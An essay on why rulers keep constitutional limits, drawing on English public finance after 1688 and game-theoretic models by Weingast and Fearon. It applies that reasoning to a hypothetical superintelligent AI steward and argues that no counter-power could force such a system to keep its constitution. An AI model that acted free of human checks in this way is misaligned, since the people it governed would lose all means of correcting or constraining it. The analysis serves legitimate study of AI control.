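# Self-enforcing constitutions and the balance of power under a superintelligent steward

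## What makes a powerful ruler's promise credible

Political economists have long asked why rulers who command the army and the police obey constitutional limits. One answer is that lasting constitutions are self-enforcing, meaning that every major party, including the ruler, prefers keeping the rules to breaking them, given what the others would do after a breach. Some people now expect or hope that an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humanity will govern on humanity's behalf. Whether a constitution could bind such a system depends on what makes constitutions bind any ruler.

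### A loan to a king

In 1604–05 the English Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363 of it. It borrowed just under £100,000 more in 1617 and did not repay that loan until 1628. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, an article on seventeenth-century English government and public finance, describe these as "forced loans", because the Crown obtained most of them by threat. Some who refused to contribute in 1626 went to prison. A merchant could take an ordinary debtor to court, but the king paid the judges and could dismiss them, and he did dismiss chief justices who ruled against him.

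The king's bad record also hurt him. Lenders who expect to wait eleven years for their money will not willingly lend it at a rate the borrower wants to pay. Before the loan, a king gains if lenders believe his promise to repay. Once he has the money, he gains by not repaying, and the lenders can see this in advance. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a party would gain by making a promise now, but nobody believes it because the party would also gain by breaking it later. The king lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have reason to believe because, when the time comes, keeping it will still be in his interest or somebody will still be able to force him to keep it.

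Even a ruler without greed can make a promise that nobody believes. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, a law review article on why constitutions bind anyone, quotes an example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A well-meaning government would prefer that nobody build houses on a certain flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams or levees there. But everyone knows that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best thing the government can do, so people build there anyway and the government puts up the levees.

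### Where the enforcers run out

Private people solve most of their commitment problems with outside help. Under contract law, a party who has to perform first can count on the state to compel the other side to perform or pay compensation. This third-party enforcement also benefits the person who could be compelled, who can now make deals that nobody would otherwise accept. Where the law cannot enforce a deal, people can hand over collateral or rely on the other side's wish to do business again.

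Governments can write their promises into treaties and constitutions, but, as Levinson points out, no super-state will enforce those documents the way a court enforces a lease. Citing courts as the enforcers of a constitution doesn't solve the problem, Levinson argues, because it leaves unexplained why people with soldiers and money obey courts that have neither. A special guard to protect the court would raise the same question about the guard. However many enforcers a constitution has, no further enforcer controls the last one.

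When no outside party can enforce a constitution's rules, the constitution must be self-enforcing. North and Weingast take this to mean that the major parties to the bargain still have an incentive to abide by it after they have made it. Their incentive has to last because many bargains look good to everyone at signing but give someone a reason to break them later.

In game theory, a self-enforcing rule is an equilibrium, meaning a set of plans, one for each party, in which no party can do better by changing its own plan while the others keep to theirs. The plans include what each party would do after a breach, even if no breach ever happens. For example, a king may pay his debts for forty years because of what his lenders would do if he defaulted, even though he never does.

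### What the future is worth to the borrower

Repeated dealings can partly replace the missing enforcer. Suppose a king borrows 100 every spring, uses the money in a way that is worth 130 to him, and owes 110 in the autumn. Each loan he repays leaves him 20 better off. If he ever defaults, nobody lends to him again. Every autumn he therefore chooses between keeping the 110 he owes and gaining 20 a year from the next year onward.

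His choice depends on his discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next period compared with the present one. At 0.9, next year's 20 is worth 18 to him today, the following year's 20 is worth 16.2, and the endless series adds up to 20 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 180. That is more than 110, so he pays. At 0.8, the same series is worth only 20 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 80, so he keeps the money. He pays if his discount factor is above 110/130, or about 0.85.

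If a king is patient enough to repay his loans, honest dealing is an equilibrium, but so is no lending at all. If lenders will refuse him next year whatever he does, he has no reason to pay this year, and if he is not going to pay, they are right to refuse. Calling an arrangement self-enforcing means that it can last once people expect it to, but doesn't explain how they come to expect it.

North and Weingast accept that reputation restrains rulers somewhat, but they think it fails when lenders most need it. States in early modern Europe were often at war, and a king who may lose his throne this summer cares little about his credit in ten years. In the example, war lowers the king's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8, and he defaults where he would otherwise have repaid. They also cite rulers who seized their lenders' wealth when they could borrow from someone else. Edward I of England did this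 to the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances.

The second kind of failure happens when the king is as patient as before but needs his current lenders less. In the same example, suppose new lenders would replace most of what the old ones supplied, so that cheating the old ones costs the king only 5 a year. Even at a discount factor of 0.9, the loss now comes to 45, well short of the 110 he can keep.

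North and Weingast conclude that lenders need institutions as well as the king's concern for his reputation. Their main case is the settlement after the English revolution of 1688.

### Hobbes, Madison and Weingast

Hobbes (1651) wrote in *Leviathan* that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words", referring to covenants among ordinary people. He argued that without a common power to frighten them into keeping their agreements, people will reasonably rely on their own strength. His remedy was for all of them to confer their power on one man or one assembly, which would enforce their promises to one another. But nobody would enforce the sovereign's promises to them, as Hobbes acknowledged. On his account, the subjects covenant only with each other, so the sovereign has promised them nothing and cannot be in breach. Ordinary law would not restrain the sovereign either, since the sovereign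 can repeal any inconvenient law.

In the same chapter where he says that covenants need a sword, Hobbes also discusses deterrence. He gave no number for how many people must join together to be safe. He thought a group was large enough when the enemy's advantage was not so plain that it tempted the enemy to attack. On this view, safety depends on each side's chance of winning if they fight.

James Madison, one of the chief designers of the United States Constitution, argued in *The Federalist 48* (1788) that precisely defining the limits of each branch of government in writing was not enough to enforce them. He called such limits "parchment barriers" and pointed to their failure in the American states. Virginia's constitution separated the legislature, the executive and the courts, yet the legislature had decided many questions that belonged to judges. The other two branches depended on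 it for their pay, and some of their members depended on it for their jobs. In Pennsylvania, an official council that met in 1783 and 1784 to review whether the government had followed the constitution found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, which the constitution required, and had violated the right to trial by jury.

In a letter to Thomas Jefferson of 17 October 1788, Madison explained when a charter of rights will work. He wrote that under a monarchy the latent force of the nation is greater than the king's, so a charter gives people a standard for judging the king's actions and a signal for uniting against him. In a republic the majority holds both legal and physical power, so it has no stronger force in the community to fear if it wants to oppress someone. Madison still saw some use for a bill of rights there, partly because its principles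 might become part of national feeling over time. But he had seen Virginia's bill of rights violated in every case where it ran against popular opinion.

Madison called written limits on power "parchment barriers," but he thought they could work, though only if somebody outside the ruler's control had the force to back them. The same text could therefore be powerful in one country and empty in another.

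Madison's own remedy was to arrange the government so that people with a reason to defend the constitutional limits would also have the means. Levinson argues that this plan depends on two unstated conditions. The people who hold the power must want the outcomes the constitution is meant to secure, and the arrangement that gives them the power must be hard to overturn. In Levinson's view, Madison never explained why the second condition would hold. A party strong enough to ignore a rule against seizing property may also be able to ignore a rule that lets someone else veto the seizure.

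Barry Weingast later described this difficulty as a dilemma. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995), he points out that markets need a state to protect property and enforce contracts, but a government strong enough to do that is also strong enough to take the property for itself. Weakening the government is a poor solution because it leaves people exposed to one another, which was Hobbes's original complaint. Citizens want a strong government that has a reason not to use its strength against them. In *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005), Weingast therefore asks how some constitutions give officials an incentive to respect the limits those constitutions set.

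### A superintelligent steward

The steward is an AI system, far more capable than humans, that governs or guards human civilization and whose supporters say it does so for humanity's benefit. It might run courts and armies openly, or leave ordinary politics alone and step in only to prevent a catastrophe. Its appeal is largely the one Hobbes saw in a sovereign. Governments today have no common power above them, and a steward could stop their wars, enforce the agreements they do not trust each other to keep, and prevent a small group from building a weapon that could kill millions. It would also have no children to enrich and no election to win. People who fear that humanity will not manage its most dangerous technologies alone have serious reasons to want such a guardian. But a steward able to make everyone else's promises credible would also make promises of its own, and people would need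 a reason to believe them.

### The argument in five steps

The political economy of the previous pages suggests a discouraging answer:

1. No higher enforcer stands over a sovereign.
2. So limits on a sovereign hold only if a breach costs the sovereign more than it gains.
3. That cost comes from parties with power of their own.
4. A superintelligent steward could defeat, or do without, all such parties.
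5. So no constitution would be self-enforcing against a superintelligent steward.

Premise 1 is theoretical and nearly a matter of definition, because anything that could compel the sovereign would be the real sovereign. Premise 2 is also theoretical, but it assumes more: that a ruler weighs gains against losses, and that nothing else, such as conscience, would keep the ruler within the limits.

Premise 3 generalizes from historical cases in which rulers kept or broke their promises, and from what political economists believe made the difference. The power in question is counter-power, the ability of the governed or their allies to make the ruler worse off for breaking a promise. It can take the form of an army, a parliament that can refuse taxes, or a group of lenders whom the king cannot replace. Subjects may also need to act together for their power to be effective.

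Premise 4 is a forecast about a system that does not yet exist, and it covers two situations. The steward might be able to defeat the other parties if they resist, or it might lose nothing if they stop cooperating. The loan example shows why the second possibility matters even if nobody ever fights. A king who cheats his lenders loses 20 a year, or 5 if he has found others. A steward that needed no lenders would lose nothing in any year, so its total loss would be zero whatever its discount factor. The patience that kept the king honest would therefore give the steward no reason to repay.

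Step 5 concludes that the people living under a steward would have no means of making it want to keep its constitution, and that if the steward changed its mind, the constitution would not stop it. This does not predict that the steward would break the constitution. It might keep every clause for a thousand years because it wanted to.

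## England after 1688: how Parliament bound the Crown

England after 1688 is the best-known case behind premise 3, the claim that the penalty for breaking limits comes from parties with power of their own. James II lost his throne in the winter of 1688–89, and Parliament gave the crown to his daughter Mary and her husband William of Orange, the political leader of the Dutch Republic. Within ten years the English government was borrowing on a scale no earlier English king had managed, and historians still disagree about why.

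### A Crown that could not pay its way

When the Stuart family came to the English throne in 1603, people still expected a king to "live on his own", paying for the government out of his lands, customs duties and feudal rights and asking Parliament for taxes mainly in wartime. Crown lands then produced about half of the annual revenue. Elizabeth I had already sold a quarter of them after war with Spain, James I sold another quarter, and Charles I sold the rest. Each sale covered a shortfall but made later shortfalls larger. In 1617 revenue was £450,000 and spending was £486,000.

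Parliament could have made up the difference, and its members offered to do so in return for limits on the king's powers. The Stuarts usually refused the terms and sent Parliament home. They turned to money they could raise without its consent, including the forced loans. North and Weingast list four of these loans and what happened to each:

| Year | Amount | Interest rate | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
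| 1604–05 | £111,891 | 10% | About £20,000 still unpaid in December 1609 |
| 1611–12 | £116,381 | 10% | £112,000 still unpaid in July 1616 |
| 1617 | £96,466 | 10%, which the Crown cut to 8% in 1624 | Unpaid until 1628 |
| 1625 | £60,000 | 8% | Unpaid until 1628 |

The loan of 1617 had a term of one year. When it came due, James I paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He demanded another renewal every year after that, and for several years he paid no interest either.

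People other than lenders also learned to distrust the Crown. James sold baronetcies for £1,095 each and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640 Charles I's government seized £130,000 in gold and silver that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety, bankrupting many of them.

Charles II again put an urgent need for money ahead of his reputation as a borrower. By 1672, when a war with the Dutch began, he owed more than £1 million. He stopped payment and converted his creditors' short-term notes into long-term loans. Much of the interest on those loans was still unpaid when the Revolution came.

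### The settlement and what held it together

Parliament had beaten a king before 1688. In 1641 it abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court that could reverse judgments against the Crown, and it then fought and won a civil war. Charles I was beheaded in 1649. North and Weingast think the opposition would probably have failed if the Crown had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish crowns did. But England's attempts to govern without a king failed, and the monarchy returned in 1660.

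The restored Stuarts came close to escaping Parliament's control. In the 1680s the Crown withdrew the charters of many towns that elected members of Parliament and issued new ones that favored its supporters. The towns with new charters returned 104 members in the mid-1680s, and only one belonged to the Whigs, the party that had tried to keep James II from becoming king. With the Whigs defeated, James turned on his own supporters, many of them in the rival Tory party, and they joined with the Whigs to remove him.

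On North and Weingast's account, the settlement that followed gave Parliament the exclusive power to raise new taxes and the right to audit how the government had spent its money. The king had less income that did not depend on Parliament, and he could no longer call or disband it at his discretion alone. The royal courts that had enforced his proclamations were gone. He also could no longer dismiss a judge for an unwelcome ruling, since removal now required a criminal conviction or the action of both houses of Parliament.

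North and Weingast give two reasons why William would obey the settlement. First, he could lose his throne. Parliament's side had dethroned Charles I and James II, and the settlement set out the kind of conduct that would justify doing so again. Second, Parliament agreed to provide enough tax revenue to run the government properly.

The second reason was that the king benefited. Reliable taxes removed much of William's motive for seizing property and let him fight the large war he wanted against France. They also gave him more to lose. In the earlier loan example, Parliament's offer would be like raising the king's 20 a year from honest dealing to a much larger sum, which even an impatient king would hesitate to give up.

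Parliament also made it harder for the government to cheat its lenders. It began to set aside a tax for each new long-term loan, so the king could no longer choose each year whether to pay the interest. In 1694 the subscribers to a large government loan became the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. New loans went through the Bank, which depended on interest from the old ones, so a government that defaulted would have had trouble getting the money from new loans.

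### Why Parliament did not become the new despot

A Parliament strong enough to control the king might have started seizing property itself. North and Weingast see no better motives in Parliament than in the Crown, and explain its restraint by how the institutions fitted together. Only the Crown could propose spending, and only Parliament could grant the money, which it could do only for purposes the Crown had proposed. Anyone who wanted a favor at public expense therefore needed the approval of both, and the favor also had to withstand challenge in courts that neither controlled.

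Circumstances also restrained Parliament. It had no existing machinery for regulating the economy, because the royal apparatus had been destroyed in 1641, and many interests would have fought any attempt to rebuild it. The Whigs also drew support from merchants who wanted the government to leave their business to the common-law courts.

North and Weingast credit the settlement with balancing power for "well over sixty years". They acknowledge that its designers worried far more about the Crown than about Parliament. When the Crown lost power in the later eighteenth century, the check on Parliament weakened too. The rules that restrained Parliament thus depended on the king remaining strong enough that Parliament had reason to bargain with him.

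### What lenders did with their money

North and Weingast's main evidence comes from government borrowing, since lenders lose money if they trust a government that doesn't repay. In 1688 the government owed about £1 million, or 2 to 3 percent of national income. By 1697, after a war with France, it owed £16.7 million, or about 40 percent. Annual spending rose over the same period from £1.8 million to £7.9 million. By 1720 the debt had reached £54 million, and prices were hardly higher than in 1688, so inflation had not significantly reduced the debt's real value.

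Borrowing terms improved as well. Before the Revolution the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at rates between 6 and 30 percent, while the Dutch were borrowing £5 million long-term at 4 percent. The new government paid 14 percent on its first large long-term loans in 1693 and 1694, between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and 3 percent in the 1730s. Because a borrower who wants much more money ordinarily has to pay a higher rate, North and Weingast infer that lenders must have come to see the government as a much safer borrower.

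Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, interpret the interest rates differently. They found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of war and instability, so if lenders did trust the new government more, they were slow to offer it lower rates. British rates also moved together with Dutch ones, which suggests that something other than the English constitution was affecting both. And Britain did not borrow at lower rates than European countries where property had less protection.

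Gregory Clark raised a similar doubt in 1996 about private property. If the Revolution had made property safer, investors should have accepted a lower return on it. Clark looked at returns on land, houses and other assets that charities owned between 1540 and 1837 and found no such fall.

One reply is that lenders give less credit to a borrower they distrust instead of charging him more. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, call the interest rates a "red herring" because lenders had rationed credit to the Stuarts in this way. The loan example shows why lenders would do this. At 10 percent interest, the king with a discount factor of 0.9 repaid. If nervous lenders raise the rate to 20 percent to cover the risk of default, he owes 120 and gains only 10 from each loan. His future loans are then worth 0.9 × 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 90, which is less than he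 owes, so the higher rate causes him to default.

If lenders behaved this way, greater trust would lead to more lending and need not lower the rate. The government could still have become more trustworthy, but North and Weingast would lose part of their evidence for it, since they relied on the falling rates. Their argument would then rest mostly on the growth in lending. War explains some of that growth, because William needed more money than a king at peace. But the Stuarts had also wanted to borrow more than anyone would willingly lend them.

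Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, separates long-term from short-term loans and finds a clearer break. Before 1693, England had no long-term funded debt, meaning debt backed by specific taxes, but it had £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. The interest rate on these loans fell from 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699, on Sussman and Yafeh's own figures. Short-term rates fell less, from about 10 percent in the early 1690s to between 7 and 9 percent later in the decade. Lenders may have needed a few years to trust a new kind of loan to a new government.

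On property, Cox answers Clark that charities were unlikely targets for a greedy king, and that rights to build roads or improve rivers were more exposed because the Crown had been selling them in competition with Parliament. Average yearly investment in these projects rose from £5,000 in 1660–1688 to £11,600 in 1689–1749. In a later book chapter, *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, Cox accepts that land ownership became no more secure after 1688, because it had been secure long before. The chapter also cites the historian Julian Hoppit, who studied confiscations by the state and concluded that property became less secure. North and Weingast's broad claim about property rights therefore looks weak, though their claim about public borrowing has held up better.

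### Old rules and new power

The rules themselves were less new than North and Weingast suggest. Pincus and Robinson found precedents for nearly everything in the settlement. In the Declaration of Rights of 1689, Parliament asked only that parliaments meet "frequently", but a fourteenth-century law from the reign of Edward III had already required one every year. Parliament had set up committees to examine royal accounts in 1644 and 1667, and had abolished the Star Chamber and its sister court almost half a century before the settlement. Murrell (2009) goes further, subtitling *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development* "The Insignificance of the English Bill of Rights".

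The threat of removal was not new either. Charles II and James II knew that their father had been overthrown and executed, but they still evaded Parliament. Pincus and Robinson also consider the threat too blunt to govern ordinary conduct. The settlement did not define how serious a violation had to be to justify revolt, and it gave Parliament no way to assemble if the king did not call it. William vetoed laws and suspended Parliament when he expected it to pass a bill he disliked, and nobody revolted over this.

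Yet Pincus and Robinson agree with North and Weingast that 1688 brought an important change. Parliament met every year afterward, for an average of 112 days, almost twice as long as before, and passed more than twice as many laws per session. It had failed to push Charles II into a war in 1678, but in 1689 the House of Commons successfully urged William to declare war before he was ready.

William had also given up revenue and powers that earlier kings had kept. English kings had received the customs duties for life since the reign of Henry IV. William wanted the same but got them for only four years. He agreed to abolish the Hearth Tax, which had brought James £200,000 a year, although he told a leading politician that the men who persuaded him to abolish it wanted a republic. When a judge ruled in 1689 that only Parliament could create overseas trading monopolies, William did not act against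 the ruling or the judge.

Pincus and Robinson attribute this to a shift in wealth and power that had begun before 1688, rather than to William's character. Trade had enriched merchants, manufacturers and townspeople, many of whom supported the Whigs. William had good reason to want a strong monarchy. He was a Stuart on his mother's side and had come to power in the Netherlands after mobs killed the leaders of the republican party. But his first aim was to stop Louis XIV of France from dominating Europe, and only the Whigs were willing and able to pay for the war that required, while the Tories wanted a shorter and cheaper one.

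Pincus and Robinson do not think war alone gave Parliament its new power. English kings had fought wars for centuries without giving up authority, and Louis XIV fought the same wars as William without having to share power. In England, a king who needed money faced an organized party that could supply it and had its own plans for the state. But they leave open exactly what made the new arrangement self-enforcing.

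### A shorter leash

According to Cox, the important change was in how long Parliament's grants of money lasted. James II received most of his income for life, along with some customs duties for five or eight years. Parliament could threaten to let those duties expire if it disliked what he did, but a threat to act in eight years had little force. At a discount rate of 10 percent, losing £100 in eight years is like losing £47 today, while losing it in one year is like losing £91.

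Cox used this reasoning to measure how much of each king's income Parliament could cut off. William and Mary's income averaged about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox treated £0.7 million as permanent. Parliament could end the other £2.2 million within a year. Discounted by one year at 10 percent, that is worth about £2 million, or 69 percent of their total income. For James the figure was 7 percent. Both kings faced a Parliament with an ancient right to refuse new taxes, but a refusal would have threatened about ten times as large a share of William's income.

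Parliament also gained control over new borrowing. William resisted this until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and one of his customs grants was about to expire. Without that control, a king could have borrowed whenever Parliament cut his tax revenue, then waited for Parliament to give in.

If Parliament had cut off William's money while English troops were fighting in Flanders, it might have lost a war that many of its members wanted to win. Both sides knew this, which made the threat less believable. Over the following years Parliament settled on a milder punishment. The king had to act on the advice of ministers, and Parliament could withhold money until he dismissed a minister whose advice it disliked. Losing a minister hurt a king much less than losing an army, so he would usually give way before Parliament had to withhold anything. Cox, like Pincus and Robinson, therefore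 thinks that dethronement mattered much less than North and Weingast believed.

Cox adds that Parliament's position was stronger because, after the Revolution, the government's legal authority to spend money on the armed forces lapsed every year unless Parliament renewed it. If the king and Parliament failed to agree, the army lost its funding without Parliament having to pass anything.

These limits gave William less freedom than James had, but far more money. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685. They had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700, because members of Parliament would grant more money once they could see and control how ministers spent it. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, cites research finding that by the eighteenth century England was the only European country with both a highly capable state and strong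 limits on its executive.

### What the people with the veto wanted

A body that can stop a government from breaking the terms of a loan does not always want to. North and Weingast emphasize that after 1688 several parties could each veto a change to those terms. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that such vetoes are neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to be trustworthy. Lenders who control a single all-powerful assembly can protect themselves without a second one, and adding assemblies does not help if people who would profit from default control them all.

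The English Parliament could easily have been of the second kind. Most members were landowners, and few represented the London financiers who had lent the money. Taxes on land helped pay the interest, so many members could have cut their own taxes by defaulting.

Vetoes can even cause a default. Suppose the government owes lenders 100 and the tax set aside for them raises only 80. Paying in full requires a new tax of 20, which the Commons, the Lords and the king must all approve. If any of them refuses, the lenders lose 20. Requiring a fourth body's approval would add another way for the tax to be blocked. Cox makes the same point against North and Weingast, and concludes that Parliament's useful power was its control over new borrowing, since no veto could guarantee repayment when revenue fell short.

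Stasavage thinks that lenders were safe because they belonged to the Whig coalition, which also included landowners who cared about religion and foreign policy. These landowners supported repayment in return for the financiers' support on other questions, and party leaders had ways to make members vote together. Lenders' confidence therefore depended on which party was in control. In *Partisan politics and public debt*, Stasavage (2007) finds that the financial revolution was consolidated only in 1715, when a long period of Whig dominance began. Before then, lenders feared a Tory government, and Pincus and Robinson report that when the Tories took office in 1710, Whig financiers refused to lend to the new government and set off an international financial crisis.

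In 1715 somebody in France proposed limiting the monarchy with representative institutions to make it easier to repudiate the royal debt. Stasavage argues that even if France had adopted such institutions, its lenders would have had too few allies in them to be safe from default.

### Was counter-power necessary?

The power to resist the Crown was not enough. Parliament had enough force in the 1640s to defeat a king in war, yet a generation later his sons were evading its limits again. It also needed ways to punish small violations without starting another civil war, and a majority that wanted to use them. The people a limit protects may not be the people who can enforce it. Lenders in London held few seats in Parliament and relied on allies who might have been better off abandoning them.

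It is harder to tell from one country whether counter-power was necessary. North and Weingast admit that one could plausibly argue that England's legal traditions would have forced responsible government on the Stuarts anyway. Lenders also trusted some kings who answered to no strong parliament. In the early 1690s, when the English Crown was paying 10 percent on short-term loans, France could borrow long-term at 5 percent and Austria at 5 to 6 percent. Cox explains that these rulers controlled taxes enough to raise the repayment money on their own. A ruler can therefore be a good credit risk without being under anyone's control, at least while repayment suits him.

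Borrowing is only one kind of promise, and the best evidence for necessity comes from the English constitution. If Pincus and Robinson are right that most of the rules were old, then England had nearly the same rules before and after 1688, and kings began to respect them only when Parliament became stronger. The change also happened under a king who wanted power as much as his predecessors had. James II had tried to undermine both sources of Parliament's strength. He tried to fill it with his supporters, and he planned to draw a permanent income from an overseas empire so that he would seldom have to ask it for money. If he had succeeded, the old laws would have remained, but hardly anyone could have made him follow them.

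England therefore supports premise 3 fairly well, though it does not prove it. It also suggests that Parliament's most important day-to-day power was its ability to refuse the king something he needed. William could not fight Louis XIV without money that Parliament controlled. A king with no such need would have had only rebellion to fear, and that fear had not been enough to restrain James.

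## How subjects act together to hold a ruler to the rules

Subjects may have enough power to stop a ruler and still fail to use it, because each group has reasons to let others resist or to keep the ruler's favor. In England, Whigs and Tories joined to remove James II only after he had turned on both. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, built a small model of this problem and applied it to England in 1688, among other cases.

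### A ruler and two groups

The model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. Each year the ruler either respects the rights of both groups or commits a transgression against one or both of them. A transgression is a breach of the limits he is supposed to respect. The groups see what he has done, and each decides whether to challenge him or acquiesce. A group loses something by challenging him, and the transgression is reversed only if both groups join in.

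Suppose each of two groups has 8 units a year when the ruler leaves it alone, and the ruler has 2. When he transgresses against a group, he takes 3 from it. A group that challenges him loses 1. If both groups challenge him, they recover what he took and remove him, and he gets nothing.

| Ruler's choice | Group A | Group B | Ruler gets | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both groups | Acquiesces | Acquiesces | 2 | 8 | 8 |
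| Takes from B | Acquiesces | Acquiesces | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Takes from B | Acquiesces | Challenges | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Takes from B | Challenges | Acquiesces | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Takes from B | Challenges | Challenges | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Takes from both | Acquiesces | Acquiesces | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Takes from both | Acquiesces | Challenges | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Takes from both | Challenges | Challenges | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the ruler takes from B alone, A has 8 by staying out and 7 by joining a challenge, whatever B does, so A stays out. B would lose another 1 by challenging alone and recover nothing, so B acquiesces too. The ruler has 5 instead of 2 and can do the same every year.

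The ruler also has a reason to take only from B. If he took from A as well, each group would have 7 after a joint challenge but only 5 if neither challenged him, so they might well unite. James II made roughly this mistake. A more careful ruler would pay A not to join a challenge. If he gave A 1 of the 3 he took from B, A would have 9 and he would still have 4.

A better outcome is possible when the same groups face the ruler year after year. Suppose both groups challenge him whenever he wrongs either of them, and each expects that if it ever fails to help, the other will never help again and the ruler will take from both. If the ruler takes from B, A loses 1 this year by helping, but it loses 3 a year from next year onward if it stays out. At a discount factor of 0.9, those later losses are worth 3 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 27 today, so A helps even if the ruler offers the bribe of 1. Without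 the bribe, A would help at any discount factor above 0.25. The ruler can expect 0 if he transgresses and 2 if he doesn't, so he respects both groups and nobody has to challenge him.

Each group is as strong when the ruler robs B forever as when he leaves both alone. Which outcome occurs depends on what A expects to happen after it abandons B. A has a strong reason to help B if it expects to be the ruler's next victim, but none if it expects to remain his favorite. Weingast thinks citizens will struggle to solve this problem without some central help, because the groups are in different positions and want different things from the ruler.

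### A constitution as a signal

Even groups willing to defend each other have to agree on when to do it. B may see a new tax as theft while A sees it as ordinary politics. If A does nothing, B can't tell whether A has abandoned their understanding or doesn't think anyone has broken it.

A written constitution can help by providing a focal point, a publicly known standard that lets many people expect the same response from one another. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea, argued that when a game has several equilibria, anything that draws everyone's attention to one of them can make it sensible for each person to play it. If a constitution forbids the king to tax without Parliament's consent and he does it anyway, A and B both know that he has broken the rule, and each knows that the other knows it.

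Madison told Jefferson that a charter of rights could be a signal for uniting "the superior force of the community". Hadfield and Weingast make a similar argument about law in general in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*. They ask how ordinary people could enforce rules without a central authority, by refusing to deal with offenders or damaging their reputations. People would need a reason to take part in the punishment and a shared way of deciding what deserves it. In their model, this works only if the institution that states the rules makes them clear, stable and open to all, qualities people usually value in law for other reasons.

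*Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. Sonia Mittal and Weingast have tried to explain why some constitutions last longer, using the United States as their main case. A later article, *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015), gives three conditions. The constitution must lower the stakes of politics for ordinary citizens and powerful elites, create focal points that help citizens unite against officials who break the rules, and allow adaptation over time.

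Lower stakes matter because people who fear a government will support unconstitutional ways of stopping it. If a party expects to lose 10 when its rivals govern without limits, and to lose 4 by supporting a coup, it will support the coup. If the constitution keeps its rivals from taking more than 2, the party would do better to accept defeat and wait for the next election.

Jacobi and her co-authors use the Takings Clause of the United States Constitution as an example. The clause requires the federal government to pay compensation when it takes private property. They argue that its drafters meant it to reassure property owners and give them a clear standard for uniting against the government, at a time when few state constitutions had a similar rule. The property it protected included slaves. The clause lowered the stakes for slaveholders, who had the power to break up the union, while the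 people they enslaved had no part in the bargain.

That bargain was also unstable. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery, which brought repeated crises and then the Civil War. In their account, self-enforcing democracy returned after a compromise in 1877, but only for white men.

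The main weakness of the first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was that it was hard to change, because every state legislature had to approve any amendment. In 1781 Congress asked for the power to levy a 5 percent duty on imports so that it could attract foreign loans, but Rhode Island effectively blocked the proposal. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes how Congress continued to depend on the states for money, even though each state gained by letting the others pay. Congress could not punish states that did this. The 1787 convention gave up on amending the Articles and wrote a new constitution.

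### Nine citizens and a ruler

Both groups in Weingast's game can see whatever the ruler does. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), the political scientist James Fearon extends the game to many citizens and drops this assumption. He asks why people need elections at all. If the threat of revolt can make a ruler hold elections and accept the results, the same threat might make him govern well without them.

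In Fearon's model, a ruler has resources worth *v* each year. He decides how much to give each of *n* citizens and keeps the rest. Each citizen can then protest at a cost of *c*. If at least *k* citizens protest, the ruler is replaced and gets nothing from then on. Suppose there are nine citizens, five protesters are enough to remove the ruler, the resources are worth 100, a protest costs 2, and everyone's discount factor is 0.9.

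If every citizen can see what all the others receive, together they can get as much as 90 a year, or 10 each. The ruler then keeps 10 a year, which makes his office worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. He would get the same 100 by keeping everything for one year and then losing power, so he has no reason to cheat. If the citizens demanded more than 90, he would keep everything for that year and give up his office.

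The citizens' threat is credible because they have a collective reputation to lose. Each expects that if citizens let a breach pass, nobody will ever protest again and every later ruler will take everything. A citizen loses 2 by protesting, while 10 a year from next year onward is worth 90 today. But the same game also has an equilibrium in which the ruler takes everything from the start and nobody protests, because a lone protester would lose 2 and change nothing.

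The bargain can also leave people out, because a self-enforcing constitution protects the people whose cooperation it needs, and they may be a small part of the population. Since five citizens can remove the ruler, five could split the 90 and get 18 each while the other four got nothing. If two were enough, they could get 45 each. Fearon compares this to dictatorships that depend on a few groups, such as the army and large landowners, and to countries where a small group can take over the state in a coup. The American compromise over slavery also fits this pattern.

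In a large country, people rarely know what the government has done to everyone else. Suppose each citizen sees only his own share, and a protest by one person goes unnoticed, perhaps because the police break it up before others hear about it. Fearon proves that, under these assumptions, every citizen gets nothing in any equilibrium where no protests actually occur.

The proof starts by supposing that some citizen receives 10. If the ruler kept that 10 for himself, the victim would know, but it takes five protesters to remove him. The other eight citizens would have received their usual shares and would see no reason to protest. The ruler could therefore take the 10 without risk. He could do this to any of the nine, so none of them can count on receiving anything. Five of them could still remove him, but they never learn at the same time that they should.

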